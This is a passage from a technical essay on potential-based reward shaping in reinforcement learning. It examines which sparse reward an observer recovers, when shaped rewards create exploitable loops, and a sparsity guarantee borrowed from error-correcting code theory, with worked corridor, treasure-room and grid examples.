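| L2 cost | 3 | −3, −3, −1, 0, 7 |
| Optimal advantage | 10 | −10, −10, −8, −7, 0 |

When more than half of the actions have the same payoff, that payoff is both the most common one and the median, so minimising L0 and minimising L1 give the same reward. If those actions are optimal, as in a task where nearly anything is acceptable except a few errors, that reward is the advantage function. If they are equally poor, for example because they achieve nothing, they get zero reward and the better actions get positive rewards, so the reward is goal-like.

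Which actions form the majority depends on how we weight them. Suppose the payoffs are (0, 0, 0, 10) again, but we weight each action by how often an expert takes it, and the expert takes the fourth action 70% of the time. Subtracting 0 gives a weighted L1 norm of 0.7 × 10 = 7, while subtracting 10, which gives the advantage function, reduces it to 0.3 × 10 = 3. The advantage function therefore has the smaller norm, even though three of the four actions are bad.

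### When other states lead into it

If other states lead into s, its potential also appears in the rewards for arriving there. A transition from state u into s with reward r has the shaped reward r + γΦ(s) − Φ(u), which is zero when

Φ(s) = (Φ(u) − r)/γ.

Each incoming transition therefore adds another number to the list of payoffs. If an action leads to another state s' instead of ending the episode, its payoff is r + γΦ(s'). With the potentials of the other states fixed, L0 still selects the most common number in the combined list, L1 selects a weighted median, and L2 selects a weighted mean. Outgoing transitions have weight 1 in both the median and the mean, while incoming transitions have weight γ in the median and γ² in the mean.

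Suppose one unrewarded action in each of four other rooms leads to the state with payoffs of (0, 10, 10, 10), and every room has a potential of 0. The list now contains five zeros and three tens. The most common number is 0, so L0 keeps the designer's three rewards, even though most of the state's actions are optimal.

However, the rooms' potentials can also be changed. With γ = 0.9, raising each of them to 9 would cancel the reward for moving into a state with a potential of 10. If the rooms have no other actions and nothing leads into them, this creates no new nonzero rewards, and the sparsest reward is again the single penalty of −10. But if each room also has an exit with a reward of 0, raising the room's potential creates a penalty of −9 for using that exit. The advantage function would then have five nonzero entries, compared with three in the designer's reward.

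Applying the rule one state at a time may also miss the best solution. For the door reward in the corridor, all the potentials are 0. One step from the door, the list contains 1 for reaching the door, 0 for stepping back and 0 for arriving from two steps away, so the weighted median is 0. In the other two states, every number on the list is 0. No change to a single potential can lower the L1 cost, but changing all three together lowers it from 1 to 0.442. The linear programme finds this solution because it adjusts every potential at once.

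### When rewards may only be penalties

Some designers describe a task purely in terms of penalties, such as those for time, fuel or damage. Suppose we therefore consider only representatives whose expected reward r_Φ(s, a) is never positive, and that the L1 norm weights each state-action pair by its discounted visits under some policy π, so that a visit at time t counts γ^t. The representative with the smallest L1 norm is then always the optimal advantage function, even if π is a poor policy, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state.

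The restriction on signs sets a lower limit on the potential. If no expected reward is positive, no policy can have a positive value. The optimal value after shaping is V* − Φ, so Φ ≥ V* in every state.

The cost can then be written in terms of the potential. Since no expected reward is positive, its absolute value is just its negative, and the weighted sum of absolute rewards is minus the policy's expected discounted return:

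cost = −E[r_Φ(s0, a0) + γr_Φ(s1, a1) + γ²r_Φ(s2, a2) + …].

Shaping lowers the value of every policy by Φ, so the expected return from start state s0 is V^π(s0) − Φ(s0). Hence

cost = E[Φ(s0)] − E[V^π(s0)],

where both averages are over the start states. The second average does not depend on the potential. The first rises whenever Φ rises in any state where the policy may start. The cheapest potential is therefore the lowest one allowed. No allowed potential is below V* anywhere, and V* itself is allowed because A* is never positive, so V* is the only minimum.

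The minimum cost is E[V*(s0) − V^π(s0)], the amount by which π falls short of an optimal policy. For a robot that starts at random in one of the corridor's three states and then moves at random, this minimum is 0.34. A potential of 2 in all three states also makes every reward negative, but its cost is 1.44.

This minimisation is the standard linear programme for computing an optimal value function, which minimises the average of Φ subject to Φ(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s')] for every state and action. Choosing the reward this way therefore amounts to solving the task.

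If the policy never starts in some states, more than one potential may reach the minimum. For example, if the robot always starts one step from the door, the potential two steps from the door can be anything between 0.9 and 1.11 without changing the quantity being minimized, as long as the potential three steps away is 0.9 times as large.

The result also holds only if the restriction applies to expected rewards. Suppose instead that every individual outcome must have a reward of zero or less. On the slippery floor, V* breaks this rule because it gives a reward of 0.024 for arriving. The lowest allowed potential next to the door is 1, which gives a reward of 0 for arriving and −0.1 for slipping. In general, the lowest allowed potential is the optimal value function of an agent that could choose each action's outcome as well as the action itself.

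Much of this result comes from requiring that rewards are never positive. With payoffs of (0, 0, 0, 10), this requirement forces Φ to be at least 10, which rules out the designer's reward. The designer's reward can also be missed when it contains only penalties. A penalty of 1 for every step in the corridor gives optimal values of −1, −1.9 and −2.71. The never-positive representative with the smallest penalties replaces this step penalty with penalties of 1.71, 1.54 and 0.73 for stepping back from one, two and three steps away, and gives no penalty for walking forwards. Without the requirement, a potential of −10 in all three states turns the step penalty into a single reward of 9 for reaching the door, which is the sparsest representative by the L0 count.

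### Data from a single policy

The advantage function has an even greater benefit when we measure sparsity only on recorded behaviour. Suppose the environment and the policy π are both deterministic, and all the data come from π. Each recorded state s then has a single recorded step, to a state s', and the value function satisfies V^π(s) = R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s'). Shaping with V^π gives

R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s') − V^π(s) = 0

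on every step in the data. The corridor expert's three forward steps were one example, but the result does not depend on the path ending or avoiding loops. If a robot earned 1 for each push against the far wall and pushed for ever, the value there would be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the shaped reward would be 1 + 9 − 10 = 0.

L0, L1 and the logarithmic measure all reach zero, their lowest possible value, on such data, whatever the original reward was. More trajectories from the same policy don't change this, because they only repeat the same steps or add new states with one step each.

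The effect on rewards outside the data depends on the policy. If the expert is optimal and visits every state, the potential must be V*, and the unrecorded actions receive the penalties of the advantage-like reward. Measuring sparsity on this data therefore fails to recover the door reward, even though the expert always reaches the door. If the data instead come from a robot that always steps back, starting from each of the three states in turn, the potential must be zero, so the door reward is recovered unchanged even though the robot never reaches the door.

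Randomness in the environment removes some of these zeros. Next to the door on the slippery floor, the expert's data contain two outcomes of the same action, and no potential makes the reward zero for both. A potential of 1 minimizes the L1 objective, which changes the reward for arriving from the designer's 1 to zero and leaves a penalty of 0.1 for each slip.

Jenner and Gleave used data of this kind for mountain car, where they sampled transitions from expert trajectories. With such data, whether an optimiser reaches the all-zero solution depends partly on the potentials it can represent. Jenner and Gleave used small neural networks, and in some cases potentials linear in the state, which generally cannot match a value function exactly. Limiting the potential may therefore preserve some of the original reward, but the resulting reward then depends on the limit as well as on sparsity. Including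 actions that the expert did not take is a more reliable remedy, but it requires knowing the reward for those actions.

### The log-policy reward

The behaviour of an entropy-regularised expert reveals the reward up to shaping, and one representative needs no further calculation:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves, with λ = 1, that this reward explains the expert's policy perfectly and gives every state a value of zero. A state's value, including the entropy bonus, is λ log Σ exp[Q(s, a)/λ], summed over the actions. If future values are zero, Q is just the reward, so the sum becomes Σ π(a | s) = 1 and its logarithm is zero.

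The log-policy reward, λ log π(a | s), is the entropy-regularised version of the advantage function. The expert's policy satisfies λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so this reward comes from shaping the designer's reward with the expert's value function. Wherever the expert has a choice, every action has probability less than 1, so its reward is negative rather than zero. For payoffs of (0, 0, 0, 10) and λ = 5, the expert takes the fourth action 71% of the time. The log-policy reward is −11.7 for each of the first three actions and −1.7 for the fourth. As λ shrinks, these rewards approach the ordinary advantages of −10 and 0.

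The log-policy reward is defined for any policy that gives every action some probability, even if the agent had no goal. If the model of the expert is correct, it also ranks all policies in the same environment exactly as the designer's reward does. To recover the designer's reward itself, an observer must add an assumption. Economists often assume that a particular action, such as doing nothing, has zero reward in every state. This selects the advantage function of the policy that always takes that action. In the corridor, assuming zero reward for backward steps gives the door reward, while assuming it for forward steps gives the advantage-like reward.

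Sparsity could replace this assumption, but the sparsest reward can imply a goal that the robot doesn't have. Suppose a robot in the corridor tosses a coin before every step, and an observer models it as an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1. The log-policy reward is log ½ = −0.69 for all six steps, which is a constant penalty like the one above. A potential of −6.93 in each of the three states cancels five of these rewards and changes the sixth, for reaching the door, to 6.24. This is the sparsest reward that explains the robot's behaviour, although the robot has no interest in the door. The reward is needed because, in the model, reaching the door ends the episode and with it the entropy bonus. If no step earned a reward, the modelled expert would step away from the door more often than towards it.

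## How sparsity moves a reward from the outcome to the decision

A value function sets the potential of every state at once, but it is easier to see where the reward goes when one potential changes at a time. Each change moves reward between the transitions into that state and the transitions out of it. In some environments, a series of these changes moves the reward from the outcome the designer wanted back to the decision that led to it, without making it less sparse. In others, every such change adds nonzero entries, and the reward stays on the outcome.

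### The exchange rule

The shaped reward for a transition from s to s' contains the terms −Φ(s) and +γΦ(s'). Raising Φ(s) by a small amount ε therefore lowers the reward for every transition out of s by ε, raises the reward for every transition into s by γε, and leaves all other rewards unchanged.

Suppose that k_out transitions leave s, all with a positive reward, and that k_in transitions enter it, all with zero reward. As long as ε is no larger than the smallest reward on the way out, the L1 cost, taken as a sum over feasible transitions, changes by

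ε(γ·k_in − k_out).

If k_0 other ways out of s have no reward, raising Φ(s) by ε gives each of them a penalty of ε, and the change becomes ε(γ·k_in + k_0 − k_out).

The L0 count does not depend on the discount. If the k_out rewards are all equal, raising Φ(s) by their common value removes k_out nonzero entries and creates k_in + k_0 new ones.

Three cases cover most of what follows:

- In a one-way corridor, each inner state has one way in and one way out. Moving a reward of 1 back by one step turns it into a reward of γ, so the L1 cost falls by 1 − γ each time and the L0 count stays the same.
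- At a state with one rewarded exit, one unrewarded exit and one way in, the L1 cost would rise by γε, so the reward stops there.
- Where four unrewarded paths meet before a single rewarded step, the cost would rise by (4γ − 1)ε, so the reward stays on that step.

Jenner and colleagues' least-squares representative balances the rewards on the two sides of a state, so it usually leaves some on both. When a little reward moves from one side to the other, the change in the L1 norm depends on the rewards' signs, not their sizes. If moving some reward lowers the norm, moving more keeps lowering it at the same rate until the reward on one side reaches zero. Minimizing the L1 norm therefore usually moves all of a reward or none of it.

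The rule for a single state does not cover every case, because several potentials can change together. In the three-step corridor with the door, every state has an unrewarded backward step, yet minimizing L1 still removes the door reward. A backward step leads to another state with a raised potential, which offsets most of the penalty for leaving the first. Stepping back from a state with potential x to one with potential γx adds a penalty of only (1 − γ²)x, or 0.19x when γ = 0.9, whereas an exit that ended the episode would add a penalty of x.

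These small penalties add up in a longer corridor. With n steps to the door, the penalties in the advantage-like reward sum to 1 + γ − 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, this is 0.44 for three steps, 0.94 for seven and 1.04 for eight. The door reward always has an L1 norm of 1, and no other potential gives a norm below the smaller of the two. Minimizing the L1 norm therefore selects the door reward in corridors of eight or more steps. At γ = 0.99, the corridor needs at least 70 steps.

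### Two roads from a junction

A driver starts at a junction where two roads begin, each ten steps long, with no exits along the way. The designer likes the view from one of them and pays 1 for each step on the scenic road. With γ = 0.9, driving it earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.9⁹ = (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9) = 6.513,

and driving the other road earns nothing.

The exchange rule moves these ten rewards towards the junction. Cancelling the 1 on the last step adds 0.9 to the step before, raising its reward to 1.9. Cancelling that 1.9 adds 1.71 to the step before it, raising its reward to 2.71. Once this reaches the first step, the driver gets 6.513 for turning onto the scenic road and nothing afterwards.

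No transition leads into the junction, and only one of its two exits has a reward. Raising the junction's potential by up to 6.513 therefore leaves the L1 cost unchanged, and raising it by the full 6.513 replaces the reward for one turn with a penalty for the other.

| Reward | Nonzero entries | Sum of absolute rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each scenic step (designer's) | 10 | 10 |
| 6.513 for turning onto the scenic road | 1 | 6.513 |
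| −6.513 for turning onto the other road | 1 | 6.513 |
| 16.81 for the last scenic step | 1 | 16.81 |
| Least-squares representative | 20 | 9.18 |

Twenty representatives have a single nonzero entry, one for each step in the environment. Shaping can adjust 19 potentials, one at the junction and nine along each road, but it cannot change the difference of 6.513 between the roads' discounted totals. The single nonzero entry must therefore account for the whole difference. If it is on step t of the scenic road, it equals 6.513/0.9^(t−1), which reaches 16.81 on the last step. If it is on step t of the other road, it is a penalty of the same size.

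None of these 20 rewards is the designer's, and all have the same L0 count. The L1 norm is smallest when the reward is at the junction, because a later reward must be larger to make up for the delay. But the norm is the same whether we reward one turn, penalise the other or do some of both. For example, a reward of 3 for the scenic turn and a penalty of 3.513 for the other also give an L1 norm of 6.513. The least-squares representative spreads the difference over both roads, with rewards falling from 0.704 on the first scenic step to 0.273 on the last and penalties of the same sizes on the other road.

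The designer's reward is not the sparsest because the driver has only one decision to make. Suppose instead that the driver can leave the scenic road after any of its first nine steps, which ends the trip with no further reward. There are now 11 possible trips, and the designer's reward gives each a different total. A reward with m nonzero entries can give at most m + 1 different totals here, since trips that differ only by zero-reward steps have the same total. Giving 11 different totals therefore requires at least ten nonzero entries, and the designer's reward has exactly ten.

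The designer's reward still ties with others on the L0 count. For example, a reward of 6.513 for the scenic turn plus a penalty for each of the nine exits also has ten nonzero entries. But minimizing L1 now keeps the designer's reward on steps two to ten, because every state between them has an unrewarded exit. It leaves open only how to divide the first step's reward of 1 between rewarding the scenic turn and penalizing the other turn.

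### A key and a treasure

In the next task, the only outcome the designer wants is for the agent to enter a treasure room. At the start, the agent either takes a key or quits, which ends the episode. If it takes the key, three forced steps follow, and the last takes it into the room and gives a reward of 1. Researchers use similar tasks as tests. *Breaking Habits* (2025), for example, uses a corridor where the agent must collect a key at one end before opening a door at the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the door if it has the key, and −0.01 at every step.

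With γ = 0.9, taking the key is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 under the treasure reward. Set the potential to 0 at the start, and to 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the three states after the key. The reward for taking the key becomes 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and the other rewards become zero:

- from the first state after the key to the second, 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0;
- from the second to the third, 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0;
- from the third into the treasure room, 1 + 0 − 1 = 0;
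- for quitting, 0.

This key reward has one nonzero entry, like the treasure reward, but a smaller L1 norm. A penalty of 0.729 for quitting matches the key reward on both measures. The designer's reward is therefore one of five that tie on the L0 count, one for each step in the environment, and minimizing the L1 norm rules it out.

Putting the reward on the decision can help an agent learn. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) is designed to move a delayed reward back to the actions that cause it. It uses no discounting and gives each action the change in expected return since the previous action. In the treasure task, taking the key raises the expected return to 1 and the forced steps leave it there, so taking the key would get the whole reward. In the video game Bowling, which gives a reward only at the end, the method moves reward to the actions that steer the ball.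 It learned faster on average than the standard method in 32 of 52 Atari games. However, a reward that helps an agent learn to take the key does not show whether the designer wanted the key or the treasure.

### Filling unseen transitions with zero

While the building stays the same, the key reward and the treasure reward rank all policies identically. Suppose someone opens a door from the second state after the key back to the start, where the key is back in its place. Going through the door was not among the transitions used to find the sparsest reward, so it has no reward assigned. A program might assign it zero, which seems natural for a sparse reward.

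Under the zero-filled key reward, the agent can take the key, walk one step, go through the door to the start and take the key again. Each lap lasts three steps, so circling for ever is worth

0.729 + 0.9³ × 0.729 + 0.9⁶ × 0.729 + … = 0.729/(1 − 0.729) = 2.69.

Going on to the treasure room is worth only 0.729. The best policy is therefore never to reach the treasure.

The designer's reward for using the door is zero, but shaping also changes the reward on that transition. The potential is 0.9 before the agent uses the door and 0 after, so the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The agent uses the door two steps after the start, so a lap earns 0.729 − 0.81 × 0.9 = 0, as it does under the treasure reward.

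| Reward | Shaped reward for the new door | Best policy if the door gets zero instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for entering the treasure room | 0 | Finish |
| 0.729 for taking the key | −0.9 | Circle for ever |
| −0.729 for quitting | −0.244 | Finish or circle, equally good |

Filling with zero is correct for the treasure reward only because the designer's reward for the door happens to be zero. For a shaped reward, it is correct only if the original reward plus γ times the potential at the far side equals the potential at the near side. For example, moving the reward back one step gives 0.9 for walking from the second state to the third and leaves a potential of zero at both ends of the door, so filling with zero is still correct. It becomes incorrect when the reward moves back past the point where the new route branches off.

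Wiewiora states the underlying principle that potential-based shaping gives no cycle of states a net benefit. This holds exactly without discounting. With discounting, a cycle of T steps from state s back to s adds (γ^T − 1)Φ(s). This amount is zero at the start of the treasure task, where Φ is zero. It can be positive if Φ(s) is negative, but the cycle still has no advantage because shaping shifts every policy's return equally. Deleting a single penalty from the cycle removes this guarantee.

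The same loop occurs in imitation learning, where the rewards do not come from shaping. In adversarial imitation, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent receives more reward for steps that resemble the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analyses a task with two states before the goal. The expert never steps backwards, so one common form of the reward gives a backward step almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, going back to repeat the first step before finishing increases the agent's return unless the first step's reward is less than about 2% of the last step's. In the paper's example, a fully trained classifier gives the first step about 63% of the last step's reward.

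Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, simplify the problem further by giving a reward of R for every expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the end earns R by finishing. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one, it earns γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²), which is at least R when γ is 0.618 or more. With a penalty of R for each wrong action, alternating earns −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better. Penalties can therefore prevent the loop without matching any potential exactly. In the treasure task, any penalty above 0.656 for using the door would be enough, since returning to the start is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. But only a penalty of 0.9 preserves the original ranking of every policy.

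Ng and colleagues traced well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based, and new examples still appear. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for a grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, so the agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language-model agents, shows that direct rewards for steps such as checking or revising an answer may also encourage unnecessary ones.

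A reward for a decision can lead to a loop only if the agent can repeat the decision. In the door-and-key mazes of *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021), the agent gets 2 for picking up a key but cannot put it down again, so it can collect that reward only once. As Wang and colleagues point out, a one-off bonus can still change which trajectories the agent prefers. For example, if the new door in the treasure task led out of the building, an agent with the zero-filled key reward would have no reason to prefer the treasure room to the street.

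A missing reward also distorts attempts to remove shaping. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, therefore treat rewards on unsampled transitions as undefined, not zero. They shaped a constant reward of 1 with random potentials in an environment with eight states, then tried to remove the shaping with a sampled version of EPIC. This method divides by the number of transitions it expects, so a missing transition has the same effect as a reward of zero. After this step, the reward for a single transition should have been the same in all 1,000 simulations. Its standard deviation was 0 with every transition present, 2.84 with about a third missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

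### What a changed building reveals

Someone who knows only that two rewards were equivalent in the old environment must still choose which to use in a new one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward to transfer is defined only after fixing a normalisation, which means choosing one of the equivalent rewards. Choosing the sparsest is one normalisation, and the treasure task shows that this choice can fail even when the reward fits the old environment perfectly.

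Watching an expert in the new building can help tell the two rewards apart. Suppose the reward is attached to the action, regardless of what the action leads to, and the expert is entropy-regularised with λ = 1. In the original building, taking the key is worth 0.729 and quitting is worth 0, so the expert takes the key 67% of the time under either reward. In the new building, a shortcut reduces the three forced steps to one. Taking the key is now worth 0.9 to an expert who wants the treasure, who takes it 71% of the time, while an expert who wants the key itself still takes it 67% of the time.

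This works because the key's reward stays the same while the dynamics change. If the key's reward were recalculated from the potentials for the shortcut, it would rise to 0.9 and the two rewards would again lead to the same behaviour. The same distinction applies to the return door. Seeing an expert walk past it to the treasure rules out the zero-filled key reward, but not the version with a penalty of 0.9 for using the door.

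*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments in which to observe an expert. As few as two environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity that shaping leaves, if their dynamics differ sufficiently. The method first observes the expert in every available environment, then requests further demonstrations where they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives tested. Demonstrations from different environments can show whether the reward is for the treasure or the key in cases where counting nonzero entries does not settle the question.

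### A cell with as many ways in as out

In open spaces, sparsity need not move the reward all the way back to a decision. Jenner and Gleave used a grid in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for every action taken in one interior cell. Five transitions then have a reward, one for each action, and the L1 norm is 5.

Raising the cell's potential to 1 cancels the reward on the four moves out and gives the four moves in a reward of 0.9. Staying counts as both leaving and entering the cell, so its reward changes from 1 to 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9. The reward still has five nonzero entries, but its L1 norm is now 5 × 0.9 = 4.5.

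The shaped reward has a smaller L1 norm than the designer's reward, even though the two express almost the same goal. The designer's reward is for being in the cell, while the shaped reward is slightly smaller and comes one step earlier, for arriving or staying there. An agent that starts in the cell gets 1 less in total under the shaped reward, because it gets nothing for already being there. The difference in L1 norm comes entirely from discounting, and at γ = 0.99 it would be only 0.05.

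The result changes if a one-way slide also leads into the cell, because there are then six ways in and five ways out. Moving the reward to the entrances would create six nonzero entries totalling 5.4, so the designer's version would be sparser under both L0 and L1.

### Many routes or one decision

The same comparison shows when a reward stays on a distant outcome. Suppose that k starting rooms each have a key, an option to quit and a separate passage, and that the passages meet in a hall just outside the treasure room. The step from the hall into the treasure room earns a reward of 1. If the agent always takes the key d steps before that final step, moving the reward to the keys replaces it with k rewards of γ^d. The L0 count rises from 1 to k, and the L1 norm changes from 1 to kγ^d.

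With one room and d = 3, this is the original task, where the two rewards tie on L0 and the key reward has the lower L1. With two rooms, rewarding the keys takes two nonzero entries that total 2 × 0.729 = 1.458, so the treasure reward is sparser by both measures. The sparsest reward therefore tends to fall on an outcome when many routes reach it, and on a decision when that decision fixes everything that follows.

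L1 follows this pattern less reliably than L0, because discounting makes an equivalent reward smaller when it is given earlier. At γ = 0.9, minimizing L1 moves the reward back to two keys if they are at least seven steps from the treasure reward, since 2 × 0.9⁷ = 0.957 is less than 1. The distance is 11 steps for three keys and 16 for five. Minimizing L0 keeps the treasure reward in all these cases.

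The number of routes depends on the building, whatever the designer wants. A designer who wants only keys could have written the key reward for the one-room task, and that reward is in the same shaping class as the treasure reward. Five one-entry rewards tie for sparsest in that task, so no guarantee of a unique sparsest reward can cover it. Adding a second room breaks the tie in favour of the treasure, even if the designer still wants only keys.

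## When the sparsest reward must be the designer's

Ties like the one between the key and the treasure cannot arise if the designer's reward is sparse enough. The required sparsity depends on how many entries shaping must change at once, and the exact condition comes from the theory of error-correcting codes.

### The condition and its proof

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message, so that a receiver can still read it after noise has corrupted some of its entries. Any two codewords (encoded messages) differ in many places, so a word with only a few errors is still closest to the codeword the sender chose. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) studies codes over the real numbers. The sender turns a message f into a codeword Af, where A is a known matrix with more rows than columns. The receiver gets Af + e, where e is an unknown, mostly zero vector of errors.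 To find e, the receiver looks for the sparsest vector that differs from the received word by a codeword.

Choosing the sparsest reward is the same problem as decoding an error-correcting code. The potential Φ corresponds to the message, its shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the codeword, and the designer's reward to the errors. An observer who knows any one reward in the shaping class has the received word, which is the sum of the codeword and the errors.

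Let d be the smallest number of nonzero entries in the shaping term of any potential that is not zero everywhere. The condition is then:

If a reward has fewer than d/2 nonzero entries, it is the only sparsest member of its shaping class.

To prove it, suppose a reward R has k nonzero entries, with k below d/2, and another member R' has at most k. The difference R' − R can be nonzero only where R or R' is, so it has at most 2k nonzero entries, which is fewer than d. But R' − R is a shaping term whose potential is nonzero somewhere, so it has at least d nonzero entries. This is a contradiction, so no such R' exists.

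By the same count, every other member of the class has at least d − k nonzero entries. If an observer finds a member with k nonzero entries, where k is below d/2, the designer wrote either that reward or one with at least d − k nonzero entries, and the condition does not rule out the denser reward.

Zhong and Zhao (2017) call d the cospark of the matrix A in *Generic Cospark of a Matrix Can Be Computed in Polynomial Time*. *Turbo Analog Error Correcting Codes Decodable By Linear Programming* (2009) compares the cospark to the Hamming distance, the number of places where two codewords differ. The argument is common wherever errors are sparse. For example, *On PMU Data Integrity under GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2020) uses the argument to show when an operator can identify faked timing signals at the sensors of a power grid.

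No weaker condition on the number of nonzero entries would work for every reward. Suppose a shaping term has exactly d nonzero entries, and a reward consists of half of them, rounded up. Subtracting the shaping term from this reward leaves the other entries with their signs reversed, and the result is at least as sparse as the original reward.

### The guarantee on all conceivable transitions

With n states and m actions, there are n × m × n conceivable transitions. A potential that is nonzero in a single state changes the reward on m(n − 1) transitions out of that state, m(n − 1) into it and m that stay there, so the shaping term has m(2n − 1) nonzero entries.

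No other nonzero potential changes fewer rewards. Suppose the potential is nonzero in k ≥ 1 of the n states. The shaping term for moving from s to s' is zero only if Φ(s) = γΦ(s'). This holds for all (n − k)² pairs where both potentials are zero, and never when exactly one is zero. When both are nonzero, it never holds for s = s', and for two different states it holds in at most one direction, because holding in both would require γ² = 1. At most (n − k)² + k(k − 1)/2 pairs therefore have a zero shaping term. With two or more states, this bound is largest at k = 1, where it equals (n − 1)². At least n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1 pairs are therefore nonzero for each of the m actions, so d = m(2n − 1).

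For a 10-by-10 grid with five actions, d is 5 × 199 = 995, so the condition covers any reward with at most 497 nonzero entries out of 50,000.

| Reward of 1 for | Nonzero entries | Covered by the condition | Only sparsest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the goal cell from another cell | 495 | Yes | Yes |
| Every action taken in the goal cell | 500 | No | No |
| Entering either of two goal cells from outside | 980 | No | Yes |

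The first reward has 495 nonzero entries, one for each of five actions in each of the 99 cells other than the goal. Every other reward in its class has at least 500, so choosing the sparsest recovers the first reward whatever potential someone has used to shape it. Giving the goal a potential of −1/γ produces a reward with exactly 500 nonzero entries. With γ = 0.9, that reward is 1.11 for leaving the goal and 0.11 for staying there.

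The second reward, which is given for each step spent in the goal, just misses the limit. It ties with a reward of γ for every arrival or stay in the goal, since both have 500 nonzero entries. A designer who wrote either one would want nearly the same thing, so confusing them may do little harm, but the observer cannot tell which one the designer wrote.

Choosing the sparsest reward recovers the third reward, even though it lies well outside the guarantee. A potential of −1/γ at one of the two goals cancels the 490 rewards for entering that goal from outside. But it also creates 490 new rewards for moving from that goal to those outside cells, five for staying there and ten for moving between the goals. Other potentials do no better. The condition doesn't cover this reward because it must hold for every reward with 980 entries, including the least favourable one.

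### The guarantee on feasible transitions

If an observer knows the rewards only on feasible transitions, d is much smaller. A potential that is nonzero in only one state changes rewards only on transitions into or out of that state, so d is at most the number of feasible transitions into or out of the least connected state.

In a one-way corridor, each inner state has one transition in and one out, so d is at most 2 and the condition covers only a reward that is zero everywhere. Allowing backward steps raises d to 3 in the three-step corridor, so the condition also covers rewards with one nonzero entry, such as the door reward. The door reward must therefore be the only sparsest member of its class on the six feasible transitions.

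Suppose an agent in the 10 by 10 grid can move in four directions or stay put, and a blocked move leaves it where it is. A potential that is nonzero only at a corner cell changes seven transitions: two in from neighbouring cells, two out to them, and three that stay in the corner (two blocked moves and the deliberate stay). Spreading the potential over more cells changes more transitions, so d is 7. The condition covers rewards with at most three nonzero transitions, and a larger grid doesn't raise this limit. It therefore covers a reward for entering a goal in a corner, which has two entrances, or elsewhere along a wall, where there are three. It doesn't cover a goal in the interior, which has four.

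When the goal is an interior cell, the designer's reward is still the only sparsest one, although d alone does not show it. To cancel the reward of 1 for stepping from a neighbour u into the goal g, shaping needs Φ(u) = 1 + γΦ(g). Then either the step back from g to u gets a nonzero reward, or both potentials are nonzero and staying in u gets a nonzero reward. Shaping therefore adds at least one nonzero reward for each one it cancels. It also adds at least one more, for staying in a cell whose potential is no longer zero, so the shaped reward is always less sparse than the designer's.

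Checking the condition in a large environment requires a value for d, and computing the cospark of a general matrix is NP-hard. Zhong and Zhao give a polynomial-time algorithm for the largest cospark that any matrix with the same pattern of zeros can have. For shaping, that pattern depends only on which transitions are feasible. The algorithm therefore gives an upper limit on d, which can show that the guarantee is weak but not that it is strong.

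### A certificate for the L1 cost

The condition concerns the L0 count, and minimising the L1 cost may still select another reward, as it does in the three-step corridor. For L1, a separate test applies to each reward. Let the cost be the sum of w_i|r_i|, where r_i is the reward on transition i and w_i is its weight in the cost. A reward has the lowest cost in its class exactly when there are numbers y_i, one for each transition, with three properties:

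- Every y_i lies between −w_i and w_i.
- Where r_i is positive, y_i = w_i, and where r_i is negative, y_i = −w_i.
- In every non-terminal state, the y_i on transitions out add up to γ times the y_i on transitions in.

The third property is the balance condition of Jenner and colleagues, applied to the y_i instead of the rewards. Together, the y_i are called a dual certificate because they solve a second linear programme, the dual of the first.

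The proof takes one line. Balance makes the sum of y_i[γΦ(s'_i) − Φ(s_i)] zero for every potential, since the terms in each Φ(s) cancel. For any shaped reward r', it follows that

Σ w_i|r'_i| ≥ Σ y_i r'_i = Σ y_i r_i = Σ w_i|r_i|.

The minimum is unique if y_i is strictly between −w_i and w_i wherever r_i is zero, and if every nonzero shaping term has at least one nonzero entry where r is zero. Candes and Tao prove their main result by constructing a vector with the corresponding properties.

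In the treasure hall with two starting rooms and equal weights of 1, the rewarded step from the hall into the treasure room must have y = 1. For balance at the hall, the y-values of the two incoming passages must sum to 1/0.9, or 0.556 each. Dividing by 0.9 again for each earlier step gives 0.617 and then 0.686 for taking a key. Nothing leads into the starting rooms, so quitting gets −0.686. Every value except the one on the rewarded step is strictly between −1 and 1, so minimising L1 selects only the treasure reward. With a single starting room, taking the key would need y = 1/0.729 = 1.37, which is above the limit of 1, so no certificate exists and minimising L1 moves the reward away from the treasure.

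The reward for entering the goal also has a certificate on all conceivable transitions of the 10 by 10 grid. The certificate assigns 1 to entering the goal, 0.9 to leaving it, 0 to staying there and −0.019 to every transition among the other 99 cells. The linear programme therefore recovers this reward exactly.

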